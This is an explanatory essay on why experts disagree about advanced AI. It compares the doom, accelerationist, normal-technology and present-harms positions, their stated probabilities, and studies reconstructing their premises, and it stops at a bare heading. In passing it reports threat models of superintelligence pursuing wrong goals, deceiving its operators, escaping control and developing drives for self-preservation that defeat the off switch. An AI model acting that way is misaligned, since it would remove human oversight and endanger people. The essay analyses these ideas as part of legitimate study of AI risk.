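# The assumptions behind expert disagreement about advanced AI, and how they can be tested

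## The positions and their arguments

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what will happen as the technology grows more capable. Some expect it to kill everyone, while others expect it to help cure every disease. Some expect a slow transformation like the one electricity brought, and some regard all talk of superhuman machines as a distraction from the harm AI already does to people. These views lead to incompatible policies, such as a worldwide ban on the most advanced research and a race to complete it. Outsiders find the dispute hard to judge, partly because people who reach opposite conclusions often start from the same assumptions and seldom state them all.

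Some of the vocabulary is less exact than it sounds. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though writers differ on where the threshold lies. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it outperforms people at everything. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including a future in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

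As of December 2026, AI does expert work in mathematics and software. In November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and during the year AI systems found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used programs. The philosopher Dan Williams reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the length of the software tasks leading systems complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people, has doubled about every three to four months since 2024. AI has also begun to speed up its own development. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and with some caution attributed most of the current acceleration to AI itself.

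### Four positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the *doom-oriented position*: advanced AI will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless people stop or radically change its development. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. According to a Vox article, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, they want all efforts to build superintelligence to stop, even if that requires bombing data centers. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) calls for a worldwide ban and, as a first step, an "off switch". Governments would track the relevant hardware and confine advanced work to a few monitored sites, so that they could shut it down.

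Yudkowsky's objection to superintelligence is that nobody knows how to steer it. He does not oppose the technology itself. He began his career hoping to speed up its creation, and he still thinks humanity will need it to settle other solar systems before the sun dies.

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm funds AI companies, holds the *accelerationist position* that AI will transform the world for the better and people should build it as fast as possible. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he predicts a patient tutor for every child, rapid growth in productivity and wages, fewer deaths in war, and eventually cures for all diseases. He wants companies to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", with no regulatory barriers to open-source models. He sees a role for governments in using AI for defense, and he wants the United States to beat China to global dominance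 in AI. He thinks a ban would be futile because AI consists of mathematics and code that anyone can learn, and only a totalitarian state could suppress it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the *normal-technology position* in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control and whose effects will spread over decades. They compare it to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They call for better measurement to reduce uncertainty and for resilience, meaning institutions that can respond quickly to unforeseen harms. They oppose drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence, arguing that if AI turns out to be normal, these measures will worsen the ordinary ills of powerful technologies, such as inequality.

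Timnit Gebru, founder of the DAIR institute for AI research, holds the *present-harms position*, that talk of superintelligence distracts from harms AI already causes. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded to an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They objected that the letter addressed none of the existing harms, among which they listed the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. So far as they make a forecast, they expect these harms to continue unless regulation intervenes. They want companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for their products' output, and they want the people most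 affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say. They also think that talk of "powerful digital minds" is itself harmful because it encourages people to trust chatbots and to blame the machine for decisions its builders made.

### Why "optimist" covers two groups

In *What the AI debate is really about* (2024), the journalist Matthew Yglesias objects to the way journalists often reduce the debate to doomers against optimists. He argues that most of the supposed optimists have no special hopes for AI and do not expect superintelligence. He calls them "normalizers", people who see AI as the latest Silicon Valley product cycle and argue about it as they argued about crypto or social media. He thinks only a handful of people expect machines to surpass humanity and welcome the prospect. This is his impression from months of reading and conversation, and he gives no count, but the distinction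 is useful because the two groups should respond differently to new evidence. Each sign that superintelligence might arrive ought to make people less confident if they dismiss the danger because they think it never will, but it gives those who already expect and welcome superintelligence no such reason to reconsider.

A single scale also misplaces the other side. Doom or Bloom's web page *How will AI change our future?* arranges public figures between those two poles and lists Gebru and Bender between Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio, both pioneers of the field, signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, while Gebru and Bender think such warnings are part of the problem.

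Andreessen is hard to place. He promises every person an assistant with infinite knowledge and compassion, but in the same essay he calls AI "a computer program like any other". The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, calls this a bait and switch. More charitably, Andreessen may expect superhuman results from AI that remains a tool. That view is coherent, but it needs an argument that AI will remain a tool.

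### The spread of stated probabilities

People in the field use "p(doom)" for their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The Vox article gives the figures for Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI reports its own leadership's estimate, along with those of Hinton and of Jan Leike, who once led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling superintelligence. Yann LeCun, who like Hinton pioneered the methods behind today's AI, is at the low end of the range.

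| Who | Stated probability | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 99.5 percent | Superintelligence kills everyone |
| Nate Soares | Above 95 percent | Superintelligence kills everyone |
| MIRI's research leadership | Above 90 percent | Extinction, if there is no aggressive policy response soon |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | More than 50 percent | "The existential threat", with no time limit |
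| Geoffrey Hinton, as advice to governments | 10 percent | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years |
| Jan Leike, August 2023 | Between 10 and 90 percent | An extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence |
| Yann LeCun | Near zero | An existential catastrophe from AI |

The range is enormous, though the right-hand column accounts for some of it. MIRI's figure is conditional on governments doing little, so someone who expects a ban could accept it and still think extinction unlikely. Hinton's two figures differ by a factor of five, but one covers only 20 years. Yudkowsky and LeCun would still disagree however the question was worded, and finding where their reasoning diverges requires looking at their arguments, because the probabilities alone don't show it.

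### Three arguments in outline

The lists below mark each *shared premise*, a claim that the doom-oriented and accelerationist arguments both rely on to reach their opposed conclusions. Holders of the present-harms position mostly dispute what the debate should be about, so their case does not fit the same form.

The doom argument follows the five points of MIRI's essay:

1. Progress does not stop at the human level. AI that can do whatever people do is within reach, machines can go far beyond that, and AI that improves AI will speed the process up. *(Shared, except that Andreessen gives a different reason for the speed-up.)*
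2. Superintelligence will very likely behave in a goal-oriented way.
3. It will very likely pursue the wrong goals.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal to humanity.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

*Conclusion:* governments should halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers know how to align it.

MIRI uses "goal-oriented behavior" to mean only that a system keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular outcome, as a chess program does when it plays to win. The term does not imply desires or feelings. MIRI expects the goals to be wrong because companies "grow" their models through training and have no method for giving a model a chosen goal. It expects the result to be lethal because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals, and people both use resources and might build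 a rival. A reader could accept the first four points and the prediction they support, but still reject the remedy in the fifth because they think a worldwide ban is impossible.

The argument also requires high confidence in its premises. If extinction could come only through the first four points, a 90 percent probability of extinction would require them to average about 97 percent each, with each point's probability estimated assuming the earlier ones are true. MIRI replies that many other paths also appear to lead to extinction.

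Andreessen does not number his premises, but his essay yields these:

1. AI will transform society, at least as much as electricity and microchips did. *(Shared.)*
2. It will carry thought and discovery far beyond what people achieve unaided. *(Shared.)*
3. The change will come quickly and feed on itself. *(Shared in part.)*
4. More intelligence improves almost everything people care about.
5. AI has no goals of its own, and people own and control it.
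6. Existing laws and defensive uses of AI can contain criminals and hostile states.
7. The greatest danger is that China achieves dominance in AI and spreads its authoritarian use.

*Conclusion:* the West should build AI with as much speed and force as it can.

Andreessen and MIRI only partly share the third premise because they describe different causes of acceleration. MIRI describes an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress rapidly accelerates. Andreessen describes a repeating economic cycle in which machines cut prices, people spend the savings on new things, and new industries spring up. He says that AI will accelerate "very quickly", but he never says that AI itself will cause the acceleration. Accelerationists who expect superintelligence soon generally have to assume MIRI's version of the premise.

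Narayanan and Kapoor restate their case in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) as a claim about causes. Together with the original essay, it comes to this:

1. AI produces its benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. A long chain leads from a new method to a social effect. Someone must turn the method into a product, people must learn to use the product, and organizations and laws must adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit.
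3. Many of those limits lie outside AI systems, so that even AI that improves itself cannot remove them.
4. People can keep advanced AI under control without a scientific breakthrough.

*Conclusion:* the effects will take decades, and policy should concentrate on deployment and resilience.

Their standard example is the electric dynamo, which brought factories little gain for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned the factories around it. The argument doesn't require AI progress to stall, and Narayanan and Kapoor say outright that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. They do hold that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Definitions also make them wary of AGI as a milestone. One common definition is a system that can perform every economically valuable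 task, but automation keeps changing which tasks are valuable, so the milestone keeps moving further away.

The lists do not divide neatly into pessimists and optimists. On control, Andreessen agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor against MIRI, but for a different reason. He thinks a machine cannot have goals because it is not alive, while they rely on safeguards built around it. On power, he agrees with MIRI. Both arguments depend on the claim that intelligence is the main limit on what anyone can achieve, so that a large increase in it brings either immense benefits or immense danger. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this claim, since they place many of the limits outside the system.

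Neither Andreessen nor MIRI lists that claim among the points to be proved. Andreessen comes close to stating it when he calls intelligence the lever people used to make the modern world, and MIRI concedes that experiments take time but adds that a fast enough mind would need fewer of them. In many arguments, the speaker doesn't even hint at the missing step. A premise is *unstated* when the argument needs it but the speaker never says it.

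### Five kinds of premise

Premises also differ in the kind of claim they make, and *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) sorts them into five kinds. Podcast interviews with LeCun and with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers superintelligence uncontrollable, contain an example of each.

| Kind | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What a word or idea means | Controlling superintelligence forever amounts to building a "perpetual safety machine" (Yampolskiy) |
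| Present fact | What is true now or has been so far | Nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy, unstated) |
| Forecast | What will be true | An AI that tries to manipulate someone will have to deal with that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart (LeCun) |
| Causal claim | What leads to what | The assistant will block such attacks as a spam filter blocks junk mail (LeCun) |
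| Value | What is good or bad | Human extinction is unacceptable (both) |

How a disagreement could be settled depends on the kind of premise in dispute. If two people use a word differently, they need to explain what each means by it. Disputes about present facts need data, and disputes about causes need a test, if anyone can devise one. Disputes about forecasts may have to wait until the predicted date. When values conflict, people can only persuade each other or bargain. LeCun and Yampolskiy's values don't conflict over extinction, so appealing to the value of human life would not change either's mind. They disagree about how fast dangerous abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

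## How unstated premises are identified

A reader can find an unstated premise by asking what else would have to be true for a speaker's conclusion to follow. For example, Marc Andreessen said on Lex Fridman's podcast that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and he dismissed warnings that AI could destroy humanity as unfounded speculation. His conclusion follows only if those warnings are extraordinary claims. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct the argument, he took this premise for granted. Eliezer Yudkowsky would deny that the warnings are extraordinary.

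Most gaps are harder to fill because several statements could complete the argument, and the speaker might reject some of them. Researchers have tried to narrow the choice by analyzing recorded arguments step by step, reading a movement's central texts closely, and surveying experts to see which beliefs occur together.

### Extracting arguments from interviews

Koçak and colleagues applied a team of language models to almost all of Fridman's first 493 episodes. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, worked separately. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their results and made the final decision. In the September 2026 version of the study, the procedure runs as follows:

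1. The models summarize what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation.
2. From the summary, they list the guest's conclusions and the premises offered for each. They add any premise that the guest left out but the conclusion requires, and they assign every premise to one of the five kinds.
3. They sort the conclusions by topic and label each one optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
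4. Within a topic, they pair every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and ask whether a single person could hold both. If so, they discard the pair.
5. In the remaining pairs, they look for premises that contradict each other.
6. They ask of each conflict whether it would disappear if the speakers settled one of the others. If it would not, it is a *root disagreement*.

This produced 1,943 conclusions, and a typical argument had about five premises. At the fourth step, the models judged 82 percent of the pairs about existential risk incompatible, but only 37 percent of the pairs about jobs. So in most pairs about jobs, the optimistic and pessimistic statements could both be true.

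The interviews with Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the later steps. LeCun concludes that people can manage AI's catastrophic risks through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concludes that the problem of controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The models found seven conflicts between the two men's premises and classed three of them as root conflicts.

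| Kind of root | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually, through a series of smarter systems | AI will keep improving, start to modify itself and come into contact with malicious people |
| Causal claim | Many developers will have AI, so good systems can stop rogue ones | An existential failure allows no second chance |
| Present fact | Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough | An existential failure allows no second chance |

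The other four conflicts depend on the forecast of how AI will develop. For instance, LeCun compares AI to the jet engine, which engineers made safe over decades of small adjustments, while Yampolskiy compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. If they agreed on the forecast, they would have little reason to argue over which comparison is right.

Counting three roots is somewhat arbitrary. Yampolskiy's premise is the same for the second and third, so a reader could fairly treat them as one question about whether people could recover from a failure.

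The models supplied only one unstated premise for this pair, which is that no complex software has stayed free of bugs. Yampolskiy's argument depends on it, because he says that permanent safety would require flawless software but gives no other reason to think flawless software is unattainable.

The models seem to have left another gap in Yampolskiy's argument. Someone could accept that nobody can guarantee permanent safety and still side with LeCun, just as people board aircraft that nobody can guarantee are safe. To rule this out, Yampolskiy needs a premise about how much safety is enough. His point about second chances supports a very high standard, but the standard is partly a matter of values, and two people who both abhor extinction could set it differently. Neither man's extracted argument contains a value premise. Koçak and colleagues inferred, surely correctly, that both men consider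 extinction unacceptable.

### Where the disagreements start

The study compares each kind of premise's share of the root disagreements with its share of all premises in the paired arguments. A simple count of root disagreements would mislead, because a kind of premise that is common in the arguments has more chances to produce one. In the table, the second figure is the share of all premises.

| Kind of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
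|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% of roots, 28.6% of premises | 37.8%, 29.0% | 42.3%, 24.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7%, 10.7% | 47.8%, 18.9% | 10.7%, 12.1% |
| Present fact | 19.0%, 38.6% | 7.5%, 33.8% | 6.9%, 34.2% |
| Value | 11.1%, 16.6% | 6.7%, 15.8% | 29.6%, 25.7% |
| Definition | 4.0%, 5.5% | 0.2%, 2.5% | 10.4%, 4.1% |

Disagreements about existential risk stem from causal claims and forecasts more often than the share of such claims in people's arguments would predict. The excess is 11.5 percentage points for causal claims (95 percent interval about 6 to 17) and 15 points for forecasts (11 to 19). Disagreements stem from values less often than expected.

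The low figure for present facts could mean that the two sides accept the same facts, but it may also reflect the method, which records a conflict only where two statements contradict each other. If an optimist cites a fact that the pessimist never mentions, the models find no disagreement, even if the pessimist would have disputed it. The guests in a pair were usually not answering each other, and some pairs come from episodes recorded years apart.

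In the debate about jobs, almost half of the underlying disagreements are about forecasts. The economist Paul Krugman denied that robots were taking everyone's jobs, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that displacement would be modest for five years and then increase rapidly. Waiting to see what happens can settle much of that dispute, but it will not settle the one between Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the chatbot company Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda said that 80 percent of conversations with her company's chatbot made users feel better. Huberman does not dispute that figure in his argument, but he values human contact more.

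The excess of value disagreements across the whole companionship debate is small enough to be due to chance. But they make up 29.6 percent of its roots, a far higher share than in the debate on existential risk, so the method can detect value disagreements when speakers voice them. They may be scarce in the existential risk debate partly because the guests' conclusions were about whether AI will kill everyone, which need no value premise. A conclusion about how much risk to accept in exchange for curing diseases would need one.

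### What the models may have added

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. This is reassuring about the second step, but the students compared the arguments with the models' summaries, not the interviews, so they would have missed anything a summary left out or distorted. They also did not check the search for conflicts and roots. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found a given conflict about 74 percent of the time, and both matched the final decision about whether it was a root 72.5 percent of the time.

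The comparison of Andreessen with Yudkowsky shows how a model can attribute to a speaker a view he didn't express. One of the two roots of their disagreement is given as whether warnings of extinction are testable. Andreessen says they are not. Yudkowsky's extracted premises describe how an AI might deceive its operators and escape. They never mention testability, but the models attributed to him the view that this scenario is testable.

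Whether a premise is classed as stated or unstated can also vary between reconstructions of the same source. In the 2025 version of the study, which used earlier models, the argument drawn from the same LeCun interview has 12 premises, four of them unstated. One of the four is that gradual progress leaves time to develop safety measures. In the 2026 version, LeCun's argument has 15 premises, all of them stated, including one that is nearly identical to that one. The two reconstructions lead to slightly different conclusions, so comparing them is not a clean test, but it suggests that what counts as unstated depends partly on which person or model wrote the summary.

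The podcast's guests are influential, but Fridman chose them, and they are not a representative sample of experts. In the 2025 version, academics and technology executives made up more than 60 percent of those who discussed AI risk, and women made up about 12 percent. The percentages in the table therefore describe how this group argues in long, friendly interviews, and they might be quite different for a set of parliamentary hearings.

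### Reading a movement's central texts

A close reader handles far fewer texts but can look for an assumption that runs through a whole document. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, chose one text for each of three camps. MIRI's *The Problem* stands for the doom-oriented position and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for the accelerationist one. For the present-harms position they took the research philosophy of DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. They asked the same questions of each:

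- What would the society of the future look like, and is AI a solution, a threat or a means of progress?
- Who wins and who loses, and which values matter most?
- Does AI continue earlier technological progress or break with it?
- Is AI's development inevitable, or can people steer it?

The three texts answer the early questions differently. MIRI's overriding concern is survival, and Andreessen's is growth. DAIR wants technology that serves marginalized communities, and it defends the choice not to build a harmful system at all. On the last question, Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism, the assumption that AI's course is fixed, in all three texts. They argue that MIRI treats catastrophe as virtually certain without drastic action, that Andreessen treats free markets as the only way to prosperity, and that DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist.

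The premise that the outcome is inevitable seems to be read into the texts rather than found there. A forecast that something will happen unless people act implies that action matters. A doctor who says that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics, for example, believes that it can be treated. MIRI calls extinction the default outcome "if governments do not intervene", and its purpose is to persuade them to intervene. DAIR describes itself as rooted in the belief that "AI is not inevitable, its harms are preventable".

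Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that Andreessen and DAIR explicitly reject determinism, yet attribute a form of it to both. This can be legitimate, since people do rely on assumptions they disown. But a reader who attributes such an assumption has to show that the argument would fail without it. Determinism would instead undermine DAIR's argument, because resistance would be pointless if AI's course were fixed.

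A narrower version of the finding holds up better. Each text describes a choice and assumes that one kind of actor (governments acting together, entrepreneurs, or affected communities) can be trusted to make it correctly. Each text's argument seems to depend on this assumption, and readers from another camp would question it.

The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* supports the charge of inevitability. It accuses both those who predict doom and those who predict utopia of treating people as passive witnesses to an "inevitable" transformation. It is not a neutral source, since it belongs to the present-harms side. Whether AI's arrival is inevitable is a separate question.

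Besides removing the premise to see whether the argument fails, a reader can replace it with a weaker one. MIRI's case needs only the claim that companies will probably keep developing advanced AI if nobody stops them, which is much weaker than determinism. A reader can also check whether the method could have failed to find the premise. Oldenburg and Papyshev did not analyze a text from the normal-technology position, where they might have found no determinism. They find it in government policy in the European Union, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China. They count the risk categories in the EU's AI Act as an example, on the grounds that fixed categories presume lawmakers can identify risks in advance. We learn little about any one case from a concept that fits so many. The most direct check is to ask the people concerned whether they accept the premise, which researchers can do when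 they bring opponents together in an adversarial collaboration.

### A dispute with a clear dividing premise

Close reading works better where two camps agree on nearly everything else. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort experts' published statements into three groups. The *dominance doctrine* holds that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain overwhelming military and economic power. The *extinction doctrine* holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. The *replacement doctrine* holds that AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the economy or the international order.

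Supporters of the dominance and extinction doctrines both expect superintelligence soon and think AI will speed up AI research. They also agree that a superintelligence would escape control if someone built it before solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on its operators' goals. The dominance doctrine adds one premise, that somebody will solve alignment in time. This premise passes the test of removal because the winner of the race would gain nothing without it. A government that races for dominance is therefore relying on a technical forecast, whether or not its officials have ever discussed it.

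The replacement doctrine is less convincing as a single view. Under its definition, AI will not bring radically new capabilities. Yet Amadori and colleagues place in this group an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines AI doubling the human lifespan and curing most diseases. They also cite the essay under the dominance doctrine, because Amodei hopes that democracies will stay ahead. They concede that many experts do not fit neatly into one group.

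Two of the four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and the other two work at the AI company Conjecture. They therefore describe the extinction doctrine as people close to it and the replacement doctrine as its opponents. They do not cite Narayanan and Kapoor's detailed case for the normal-technology position.

### Beliefs that occur together

A survey can reach experts who have not argued their views in public. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements. Field drew the statements from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, using Claude to identify their main objections to arguments about AI risk. Field then looked for statements on which people's answers rose and fell together, and found two clusters, which Field calls AI as a "controllable tool" and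 AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

| Statement, in brief | Cluster | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 37% |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% |
| Warnings of catastrophic risk are generally overstated | Tool | 43% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | Agent | 51% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% |

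The unstated premise here is an idea of what kind of thing AI is, which would explain why someone who expects AI to have no goals also expects the off switch to work. This explanation is plausible and fits the other evidence. Control also separates the dominance doctrine from the extinction doctrine, and much of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy is about control.

One result suggests that the clusters reflect more than a general readiness to believe dramatic things about AI. Although 57 percent of respondents agreed that some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own welfare, people's answers on this had little to do with their views on the other statements.

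However, the clusters are groups of statements, and people do not divide as cleanly. If 77 percent think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent think warnings are overstated, at least 20 percent must think both. It is reasonable to hold both views, but the overlap is easy to overlook when experts are described as having two opposed worldviews.

A correlation also cannot show which belief is the premise. People might conclude that the risks are overstated because they see AI as a tool, or they might first find the warnings tiresome and then agree with any statement that counts against them. A survey can reveal only the assumptions that its statements cover. Field's list, for example, has no statement about whether AI progress will speed itself up, although that premise matters a great deal to the doom-oriented argument.

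The sample is small and unusual. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 percent responded. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer, a common problem in expert surveys. The survey included very few safety researchers, apparently seven, since their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh. Most of them came from a single program, the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, and Field ran the survey as part of the same fellowship.

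### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

Field also asked how well the participants knew certain ideas from AI safety research, including *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of systems with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the participants, 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all.) Those who knew it better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some skepticism may therefore come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

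The link is real but weak, with a correlation of −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The contrast is more striking for *scalable oversight*, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Only 15 percent of the participants familiar with it thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But fewer than a quarter of the participants were familiar with it, so the 15 percent is three or four people.

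Even a strong correlation between knowledge of AI safety concepts and concern about AI wouldn't show which causes the other. Learning about instrumental convergence might make people worried, or people who are already worried might be more likely to read about AI safety than those who think the danger is imaginary. Recruitment could also produce the correlation without either process. The published figure pools safety fellows with the other participants. The fellows know the vocabulary because it is their job, and they are far more concerned than the others, so adding a handful of them to a sample of academics and engineers creates a correlation between knowledge and concern.

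In a more direct test within the survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of low concern, the warnings should have raised concern. Opinions barely moved, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the texts. This is only weak evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation. Just 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large shift. Reading a passage for less than five minutes is also a poor substitute for knowing a field.

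## Is transformative AI inevitable?

People who expect transformative AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to cure every disease agree that it is coming. Their critics think this premise needs defending more than any other. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine, O'Sullivan describes a "manufacture of inevitability", in which repetition, investment and press coverage make a speculative scenario look like destiny. He thinks people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it.

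The academic literature gives the charge some support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as investment, chips, data and politics, and most assumed that capabilities would rise steadily. However, the review left out books, blogs and institute reports, where much of the debate takes place, and its search ended in September 2024.

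The charge is hard to judge as it stands because "inevitable" can mean three things:

1. People can build transformative AI.
2. They will build it if present incentives continue.
3. Nobody can stop them.

MIRI accepts the first two claims, even for superintelligence, but its call for a halt makes sense only if the third is false. Its researchers have drafted a treaty to bring about a halt, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets it out in detail. Andreessen comes close to asserting the third claim when he says that only a totalitarian state could suppress AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of superintelligence, so they have little reason to ask whether it could be stopped.

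O'Sullivan leaves the first claim open, rejects the third, and suggests international limits on the most dangerous AI research. He and DAIR therefore agree with MIRI, against the accelerationists, that people still have a choice. The critics' charge applies to MIRI only as far as the second claim.

### Transformationalists and skeptics

Experts disagree about whether AGI will transform society at all, a question that comes before whether it would be good or bad. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that they disagree mainly because they hold different views of history, and that technical knowledge cannot settle the matter. Fisher and Severini call those who expect a transformation *transformationalists* and those who doubt it *skeptics*. Each camp has a strong and a weak form, depending on how its members treat uncertainty about the distant future.

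| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is certain | It is likely, but it depends on conditions that might fail |
| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology that far ahead | Long-range prediction is possible, but transformationalists use the wrong models |

The strong skeptics hold quite different views. For example, the philosopher John Searle argued that intelligence is a product of biology, which rules out the first claim. The economist Daron Acemoglu declined to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead, which leaves all three claims undecided.

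Fisher and Severini trace the strong transformationalist view to a time before computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology. He later extended it to thought itself, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. That date has passed, and his argument also had a mathematical gap. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. To become infinite by a given year, it would have to double faster and faster, and steady growth in coal extraction is no evidence that this will happen.

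In 1983 the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge declared a technological *singularity* inevitable, meaning a point at which progress becomes so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before. He was less certain how it would happen. In 1993 he named three mechanisms: the continuing acceleration of technology, an intelligence explosion, and the desire for competitive advantage. The third rests on his belief that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build a superintelligent machine.

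The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technological progress as a whole stays exponential, even though any single technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then leveling off. He thinks each new technology builds on the last and grows faster. He sees the same pattern in the history of the universe since the Big Bang, and he expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s, which he calls our "destiny".

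The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a weaker claim. In 2009 he wrote that a "posthuman" future depends on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He considered both conditions likely but not guaranteed. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts.

Fisher and Severini suspect that those surveys reintroduced the older view. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, and people who take AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer. These are good reasons to distrust the numbers, but they don't show that the respondents got their forecasts from Vinge or Kurzweil. The respondents might have based their forecasts on results in their own laboratories.

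### Three questions behind the forecast

According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who takes a position on AI's future has to answer three questions, at least implicitly:

- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could people recognize it?
- Over what span of time can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, hold steady or stagnate?

Fisher and Severini argue that the answer to the third question depends on whether innovations outpace bottlenecks, the obstacles that only new ideas can remove. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress stays roughly steady. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, each one makes the next easier and growth keeps accelerating. Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof, because they must show that non-biological intelligence is feasible and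 identifiable, that history follows a stable pattern, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. To call the outcome inevitable, transformationalists must also be certain of all three.

Anyone who makes a more modest claim has less to prove. On the first question, what matters for society is what machines can do. A system that proves new theorems changes mathematics whether or not Searle would call it intelligent. A forecast of AGI within a few years requires only that progress in AI continue for long enough, not a law that has held since the Big Bang or exponential growth in agriculture and medicine.

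Skeptics' forecasts can fail too. The forecaster Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of people. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92 percent and rising. In 2024, Acemoglu made the narrower argument that AI will not outperform people where there is no good information about what outcome people want, because there it learns mostly from how people act. AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 do not refute this, because mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct.

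However, Fisher and Severini's objection succeeds against the strong form, which holds that transformative AI will arrive whatever people do. Extrapolating a curve can't rule out a war, an economic collapse or a treaty, so anyone who holds this view needs a separate argument about human choice.

### The case that nobody can stop it

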